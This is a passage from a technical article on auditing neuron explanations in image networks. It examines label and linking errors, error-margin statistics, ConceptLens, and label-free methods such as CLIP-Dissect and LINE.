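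A reader can see which links led to an answer, but the links may be wrong. Given "A man is speaking" and "A man is silent", the linker labeled "speaking" as implying "silent", so the system answered that the second sentence follows from the first. In another case, one sentence about a credit union contained "nine percent interest" and the other "one hundred percent interest". Both phrases became the statement "percentage entity interest", so they counted as an exact match.

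Feng and Bikakis examined 2,000 of the system's wrong answers, 500 from each of four test sets. Without seeing the system's choices, GPT-6 marked which links would be acceptable, and one of the researchers reviewed its work.

| Problem | Share of the wrong answers examined |
|---|---|
| A translation omitted or distorted part of the meaning | 66.2% |
| The linker made at least one unacceptable choice | 63.2% |
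| Both of these | 40.3% |
| A statement needed support from several others at once, which the linker cannot express | 11.1% |

This directly measures errors in an explanation, since the links are the system's stated reasons. It doesn't show how many of the wrong answers the links caused, because the researchers did not rerun the logic program with corrected links. In the credit union case, for example, better linking alone could not restore the percentages that the translated statements had lost.

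The sample also contains only wrong answers. The linker learned from the correct answer for each pair of sentences, without labels for which links were right, and different sets of links can lead to the same answer. The system can therefore answer correctly based on wrong links, like the concept bottleneck model that labeled a rufous belly red.

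## Testing explanations and reducing the errors

The simplest way to estimate how many links are wrong is to have a person check a random sample. For ADE20K, the sample could be 200 of its 3,169 object names. For each name, the checker looks at a few pictures labeled with it, reads what the matched class covers, and decides whether the name and the class mean the same thing.

Suppose the checker finds 20 wrong links. The estimated error rate is 10%, but another sample of 200 would probably give a slightly different figure. If $\hat p$ is the share of errors in a sample of size $n$, Wilson's formula gives a 95% interval for the true rate:

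$$\frac{\hat p + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}+\dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\dfrac{z^2}{n}}, \qquad z = 1.96.$$

If a check of 200 names finds 20 errors, the interval runs from about 7% to 15%, or roughly 210 to 470 wrong links in the whole vocabulary. If a check of 800 names found the same share of errors, the interval would narrow to between 8% and 12%.

A sample of names gives "wall" and "dish_rag" equal weight, although a wrong link for "wall" would affect far more pictures. To estimate the share of wrong records, the checker should sample from the images' object lists instead. Neither sample can reveal objects that nobody recorded, so finding those requires looking at the pictures again with a list of candidate concepts.

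Error rates also vary between kinds of scene, and a small sample gives only a rough estimate for each. If the checker spreads 200 checks over ten kinds of scene, each gets 20, and two errors in 20 are compatible with a true rate from 3% to 30%.

### Rerunning the explanation

A 10% error rate among links does not mean that 10% of explanations are wrong. Some explanations would survive many errors, while others depend on a single record. Researchers can find out which are which by repeating the search with altered records:

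1. For each object name, decide at random whether its link is right, using the error rate from the audit. If not, replace it with another plausible class or remove it.
2. For each image, add or remove objects at random, using the audited rates of missing and extra labels.
3. Run concept induction again and note the top description.
4. Repeat this 100 times or more, and report how often each description comes first.

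The first step has to change a link for all images at once, because the Kansas State pipeline matches by spelling. If it links "trolley" to trams, it does so in every image.

Statisticians treat incomplete surveys in much the same way. In multiple imputation, they fill in the missing answers several times with plausible values, analyse each completed version, and combine the results. Researchers who join two databases without shared ID numbers, a task called record linkage, can likewise analyse several plausible sets of links. If the result is a number, such as an overlap, the usual rule for combining $m$ versions is

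$$\text{total variance} = W + \left(1+\frac{1}{m}\right)B,$$

where $W$ is the average variance within a version and $B$ is the variance between versions. If $B$ is much larger than $W$, better records would help more than extra images. A neuron's name is not a number, so for names it makes more sense to count how often each one wins.

For example, suppose "appliance" is a neuron's top description only if the links for "microwave" and "dishwasher" are both right. With a 10% error rate, "appliance" comes first in 81% of the reruns. At the two ends of the audit's interval, the figure would be 87% or 72%. But the reruns also show that the result depends on those two links, which a person can check in a few minutes.

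Reruns can also produce the same wrong name each time. In the earlier example of the tap neuron, the annotator recorded 60% of the taps and 95% of the sinks, so a program called the neuron a sink neuron. An audit would find a tap in 40 (29%) of the 140 images without a recorded tap. The table shows the average coverage if the researchers use such rates to fill in the missing taps and sinks.

| How the reruns add missing objects | Coverage of "tap" | Coverage of "sink" |
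|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 0.74 | 0.79 |
| At one rate for all images | 0.67 | 0.78 |
| At separate rates for firing and quiet images | 0.90 | 0.80 |

Of the 40 overlooked taps, 36 are in images that activate the neuron. If taps are added to all images at a single rate of 29%, most of them end up in images that do not activate it, and "sink" then scores highest in almost every rerun. The audit therefore has to sample the two groups of images separately, and the checker should not know which group an image belongs to. When only a few images strongly activate a neuron, the checker can look at all of them.

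Rerunning ECII 100 times for each of the 64 neurons would take 6,400 runs. This seems feasible, because Dalal and colleagues automated their pipeline and ran the search for all 64 neurons in parallel on a university computing cluster. They don't report any reruns with altered records.

### The error-margin study

The Kansas State group tested its labels against improved annotations in *Error-margin Analysis for Hidden Neuron Activation Labels* and its 2026 extension by Dalal and colleagues. They define a label's error margin as the share of images without the concept that still activate the neuron. Using images from Google searches for other labels, they measured this margin for each neuron's top three labels at activations above 0%, 20%, 40% and 60% of the neuron's maximum.

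The researchers also tried groups of neurons with related labels, since a group fires only when all its members do. Above the 20% activation level, neuron 22 fires on 21.9% of web images from searches for things other than skyscrapers, while neurons 22, 26, 54 and 63 all fire together on only 0.9%. However, the group misses more skyscrapers. At any activation above zero, neuron 22 fires on 99.4% of the skyscraper pictures and the group on 80.6%.

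The researchers predicted that these margins would be no higher on ADE20K images. To test this, they had to know which images lacked each concept, so they used the 1,050 randomly chosen images to which crowd workers had added missing labels. Five people worked on each batch of 30 images and received $5 each, for a total of $875 across the 35 batches.

For each image, the workers ticked items on a list of 33. Some items were hard to use. The list included "tap and crapper" and had separate entries for "road and car" and "road and automobile".

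The papers don't explain how the researchers combined the five people's answers, which could make a large difference. In the experiment by Ramaswamy and colleagues, crowd workers recognised 56.8% of the concepts in a picture when the list had 32 items. If five such workers made independent mistakes, 98% of the concepts present would be ticked by at least one worker, but only 63% by a majority. Counting every tick would also add more labels for concepts that aren't in the picture.

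The table compares the error margins for some of the labels at the 20% level.

| Label | Web images | ADE20K images |
|---|---|---|
| building (neurons 0 and 63 together) | 12.3% | 5.2% |
| central_reservation | 58.0% | 34.3% |
| lid and soap_dispenser | 35.0% | 18.4% |
| buffet | 12.4% | 25.8% |
| cross_walk | 6.8% | 16.4% |
| open_fireplace and coffee_table | 4.3% | 10.6% |

Most margins were lower on ADE20K, as predicted, but those for "buffet" and "cross_walk" more than doubled. The prediction did worse at higher activation levels.

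| Activation level | Labels with a higher margin on ADE20K, of 33 | "Confirmed" labels | Confirmed labels with a higher margin on ADE20K | Wilcoxon p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 0 | 5 | 13 | 0 | 0.0001 |
| Above 20% | 5 | 15 | 2 | 0.0004 |
| Above 40% | 15 | 21 | 8 | 0.048 |
| Above 60% | 18 | 23 | 11 | 0.058 |

The last three columns come from a two-stage test. Dalal and colleagues first compared the two sets of images for each label with a Mann–Whitney test, and called the label confirmed if the p-value was below 0.05. They then ran a Wilcoxon signed-rank test on only the confirmed labels. This test checks for a consistent difference between pairs of numbers.

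They conclude that the margins from web images "hold, or are even bettered by, the ADE20K images". They also write that the test rejects the null hypothesis at every level, but the 2026 version gives a p-value of 0.058 at the 60% level, above their limit of 0.05.

The second stage is hard to interpret because it tested only labels for which the first stage had already found a difference. At the lowest level, all 13 confirmed margins fell. The p-value of 0.0001 is the chance that 13 coin tosses all come up heads, which doesn't account for this selection. "Buffet" was not confirmed at any level, so its margins never counted against the prediction.

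The researchers count "cross_walk" as confirmed at the 40% level, even though its margin there rose from 1.5% to 9.8%. A test for a decrease should not confirm an increase of this size. They may have used a two-sided test, or compared something other than the percentages in their table.

The web margins were high enough for 28 of the 33 labels at the two lower levels. They were too low about half the time at the two higher levels, although most of the margins were small on both sets of images.

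One likely reason is that the margin depends on the other pictures in the collection. Suppose a crosswalk neuron fires on 40% of streets without a crosswalk and on 1% of all other pictures. Its margin is about 6.8% if streets make up 15% of the pictures without a crosswalk, and about 16% if they make up 39%. Missing labels could also have raised the margin for "cross_walk" on ADE20K. The published percentages are consistent with 787 images without a recorded crosswalk, of which 129 activated the neuron above the 20% level. The workers would have to have missed a crosswalk in 81 of those 129 images for the corrected margin to be 6.8%.

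Errors in the web labels could explain why some of the margins fell. Pictures from searches such as "fire_escape" may also show buildings, which would make the web margin for "building" too high.

### What users see in ConceptLens

Dalal and colleagues used the margins in ConceptLens, an online demonstrator for their network of ten scene categories. A user uploads a photo, and the page shows a bar chart of detected concepts with an error margin for each. The researchers describe a lower margin as a sign of higher confidence.

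A user could easily mistake the 12.4% next to "buffet" for the chance that the photo shows no buffet. The ADE20K figures suggest that this chance can be much higher. The percentages are consistent with 887 images without a recorded buffet, 229 of which activated the neuron above the 20% level. If the researchers used all 1,050 images, the other 163 had a recorded buffet. Even if all 163 activated the neuron above that level, 229 of the 392 activating images, or 58%, would have no recorded buffet. The same calculation for "cross_walk" gives at least 33%.

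(A buffet in 163 of 1,050 pictures seems like a lot, so the workers may have added some extra labels.)

ConceptLens could instead display how often the concept appears in images that make the neuron fire, measured on pictures like the ones people upload. This would require good labels for those pictures.

### Better matches and more complete records

A dataset can store a WordNet identifier with each object name, so that the two kinds of crane stay separate. This helps only if the program can connect the identifiers to the knowledge base. For the Wikipedia hierarchy, someone would have to match ADE20K's 3,169 names to categories once, which would take about 106 hours at two minutes each. Identifiers can't fix the error when an annotator chooses the wrong meaning, which is probably why a tram was annotated in a beauty salon. They also don't help with an image search, so researchers would need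 to add a word of context to the query, as in "sideboard furniture".

When the right match is uncertain, a program can keep several candidates with a probability for each. Suppose a neuron fires on 20 salons but not on 20 bedrooms. Every salon has a "trolley" and no bedroom does. The program gives a 70% chance that the word means a cart and a 30% chance that it means a tram.

| Description | Coverage if "trolley" means a cart | Coverage if it means a tram | Average coverage |
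|---|---|---|---|
| cart | 1 | 0.5 | 0.85 |
| tram | 0.5 | 1 | 0.65 |
| mirror | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.90 |

A program that averages the scores would choose "mirror", which is not the best description under either meaning. Reruns would produce "cart" 70% of the time and "tram" 30% of the time, which is more useful. Reruns need more computing, since ten ambiguous names with two candidates each already allow 1,024 combinations, but a random sample of these would usually be enough. The probabilities also need checking. About 70% of the links that the program gives a 70% chance should be right.

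Missing labels can be marked in the records as either "absent" or "unknown". The program can then calculate the lowest and highest coverage a description could have. For example, a neuron might have 20 positive and 20 negative images, some of which people have checked for kettles.

| | Kettle present | Kettle absent | Not checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive images | 14 | 2 | 4 |
| Negative images | 0 | 15 | 5 |

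The coverage of "kettle" is between 29/40 (0.73) and 38/40 (0.95). If "sink" scores 0.85 with every image checked, either name could be better, and someone needs to check the nine remaining images for "kettle" to find out which.

Checking everything would be expensive. The crowd workers in the error-margin study cost $875 for 33 items. At the same rate, checking the 1,050 images for all 3,169 of ADE20K's names would cost about $84,000, and checking them for two million classes would cost about $53 million. It makes more sense to check only the descriptions that score near the top. Dalal and colleagues mention a related plan to use active learning, in which a program chooses the images for people to label. They also suggest pseudo-labels, which are a model's own guesses and are cheaper but introduce the model's errors.

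Dalal and colleagues also plan to try smaller knowledge bases for particular fields. A hierarchy of household objects would have no class for data tables, so a program could not link "table" to one. With a few thousand classes, experts could check every link by hand, and a search would find fewer descriptions that fit by chance. But a small hierarchy is more likely to lack the right concept. If it contained only furniture, a neuron that responds to windows would be labeled with whatever furniture usually stands near them. The researchers have not yet tested how the size of the hierarchy affects the labels.

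None of these changes repairs a model that has already learned from wrong labels, for which noise-tolerant training is a separate remedy.

### Methods that need no human labels

Several methods avoid annotators altogether. They remove some of the errors described so far, but other errors take their place.

| Method | Errors it removes | Where errors can still arise |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP-Dissect | Annotators' omissions, wrong links to a knowledge base | CLIP's judgement of which words fit an image, gaps in the word list |
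| Open-vocabulary segmentation | Omissions that depend on one annotator's habits | Objects that the segmentation model overlooks or confuses |
| LINE | Annotators' omissions, gaps in a fixed word list | The language model's proposals, the image generator's pictures |
| Measured image properties | Omissions, wrong links, ambiguous words | The choice of measurements and value ranges |

CLIP-Dissect relies on CLIP to turn every image and every word into a list of numbers, which CLIP has learned to make similar when the word fits the image. For a neuron whose most strongly activating images form the set $B$, the method chooses the word $c$ with the highest score:

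$$\text{score}(c) = \log \mathbb{E}\,[p(c \mid B)] - \lambda \log p(c).$$

The first term is high if the word fits the images in $B$. The second term, weighted by $\lambda$, penalises words that fit almost any image.

*From Colors to Classes* (Dorszewski, Tětková and colleagues, 2025) used CLIP-Dissect to name neurons in vision transformers, a type of network common in image recognition. Some neurons got names such as "aaa", "slashdot" and "fujifilm". CLIP-Dissect also named neuron 31 of the Kansas State network "mississauga", after a Canadian city, though the neuron fired on only 30% of the pictures for that label and on 57% of the others.

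According to Dorszewski and colleagues, a user study by CLIP-Dissect's creators found that about 55–80% of its neuron descriptions fitted. To exclude unreliable descriptions, Dorszewski and colleagues kept only neurons that scored above their layer's average, which left about 320 of the 768 in each transformer layer. Because the cutoff depends on the layer's average, it would keep many neurons even in a layer where every description was poor.

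Ambiguous words also caused a problem when the researchers sorted the names into categories to study how concepts change from layer to layer. They put each word in only one category. "Orange" went under colours, so a neuron that responds to the fruit would count as a colour neuron.

Open-vocabulary segmentation lets researchers keep the pixel comparison from Network Dissection without hiring annotators. A model receives a word and outlines every region of the image that matches it. The model can search every image for the same words, unlike a person who adds new names along the way. Searching 1,370 images for all of ADE20K's names would take about 4.3 million queries.

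The segmentation model probably draws better outlines on images similar to its training data, as Debole and colleagues suspect of other automatic annotators. Errors that it shares with the explained network are harder to notice. If both models mistake mirrors for windows, a neuron that fires on mirrors and windows will look like a perfect window detector. Researchers can audit the segmentation model's labels the same way they audit a person's.

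### Drawing the test images

*LINE* uses a language model to propose names for a neuron instead of choosing from a fixed word list. It starts with ten of ImageNet's 1,000 class names, five that strongly activate the neuron and five chosen at random. In each round, the language model proposes a new concept, an image generator draws five pictures of it, and the method records the neuron's average activation on them. After ten rounds and a final summary, the concept with the highest average becomes the neuron's name.

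For one neuron, the best starting name was "pool table". The language model proposed "flat surface" and later "weightlifting", which scored higher than any starting name. On average, the highest-scoring concept came from outside the starting list for 25% of neurons.

LINE does well on CoSy, a benchmark that also tests names on generated pictures. With ordinary photos as the comparison, LINE averaged an AUC of 0.95 and CLIP-Dissect averaged 0.84. However, LINE and CoSy used the same image generator. When LINE used a different one, its scores fell but stayed above those of the other methods.

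The LINE researchers therefore added a check that didn't use generated pictures. They had another vision-language model rate how well each photo fitted a neuron's name, and correlated the ratings with the neuron's activations. LINE had the highest average correlation, at 0.047, compared with 0.041 for Describe-and-Dissect and 0.024 for CLIP-Dissect. All three are low, but correlations tend to be low when most photos don't show the concept, so these figures are better for comparing methods than for judging any one of them.

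Once LINE has its starting names, a missing label on a photo can't affect the rest of its search, because LINE generates each new picture for a particular concept. But the wording of a concept can be ambiguous, so a request for "a crane" could produce the bird or the machine. The generator also does poorly on abstract ideas such as "weighted axis". LINE keeps the pictures, so a person can check them for such mistakes. LINE's score for a name also leaves out how the neuron responds to other concepts, so it can favour a name that is too narrow.

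The researchers also used an image editor to remove the named object from photos. When it removed a volcano or a steam train, the corresponding neuron's activation fell almost to zero. This is stronger evidence than a high score on new pictures, because the rest of the scene stays nearly the same. Sometimes the editor left the object in place or added visible flaws, which makes a failed test hard to interpret.

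### Measuring images instead of naming objects

*Understanding Contextual Bias in Agricultural CNNs Through Hidden-Neuron Concept Induction* (Dalal, Das and Akkamahadevi, 2026) goes furthest in explaining neurons without object names. Earlier work had found that networks can classify farm photos from a tiny patch with little or no plant in it. On one dataset of crops and weeds, accuracy on such patches averaged 91%, compared with 50% for guessing. The new study examines which visual properties of the patches activate the neurons.

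A program calculated 338 numbers for each patch, such as the strength of its edges and the coarseness of its texture. The researchers divided the range of each number into intervals and made each interval a class in the knowledge base. Concept induction then searched for intervals that separate the patches that activate a neuron strongly from those that activate it weakly.

This avoids the problem of missing labels, because every patch has a value for every measurement. If a patch's edge strength is not in the highest interval, it is in another one, so the closed-world reading is correct. To test a description, the researchers set aside 30% of the patches and calculated which of them fitted it, so they didn't need an image search.

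They count a description as validated if the patches that fit it activate the neuron significantly more, and if the difference is large enough. The second condition uses Cliff's delta:

$$\delta = P(\text{fitting patch higher}) - P(\text{fitting patch lower}).$$

It must be at least 0.33, which means that, without ties, a patch that fits the description activates the neuron more than another patch about two thirds of the time. Of the 48,013 descriptions tested, 13,164 (27.4%) passed. With that many tests at the 5% level, chance alone could produce up to about 2,400 significant results, though the second condition would remove some of them.

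The average pass rate was 40.2% in the middle layers and 12.0% in the deepest ones. Properties such as edges and texture therefore describe the deepest layers poorly, where object names are most useful.

The study relies on the researchers' choices instead of the annotators'. The researchers set the intervals for each measurement from its lowest and highest values, and the published example divides the range into five equal parts. If nearly all patches have values between 0 and 1 but one has a value of 10, the first interval runs from 0 to 2 and contains almost every patch. The neuron may respond to differences within that interval, but no description could express them.

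A language model, Claude Sonnet, chose which kinds of measurement to test in which layers. It assigned edge measurements only to middle layers, where 64.5% of them passed, the highest rate of any kind. Dalal and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate this rate from the effect of layer depth.

The descriptions are also hard to read. One class contains patches for which a particular texture filter gives a value between 0.105 and 0.150. Few people could picture such a patch. Giving the class an everyday name such as "rough soil" would again require someone to decide which patches the name fits.
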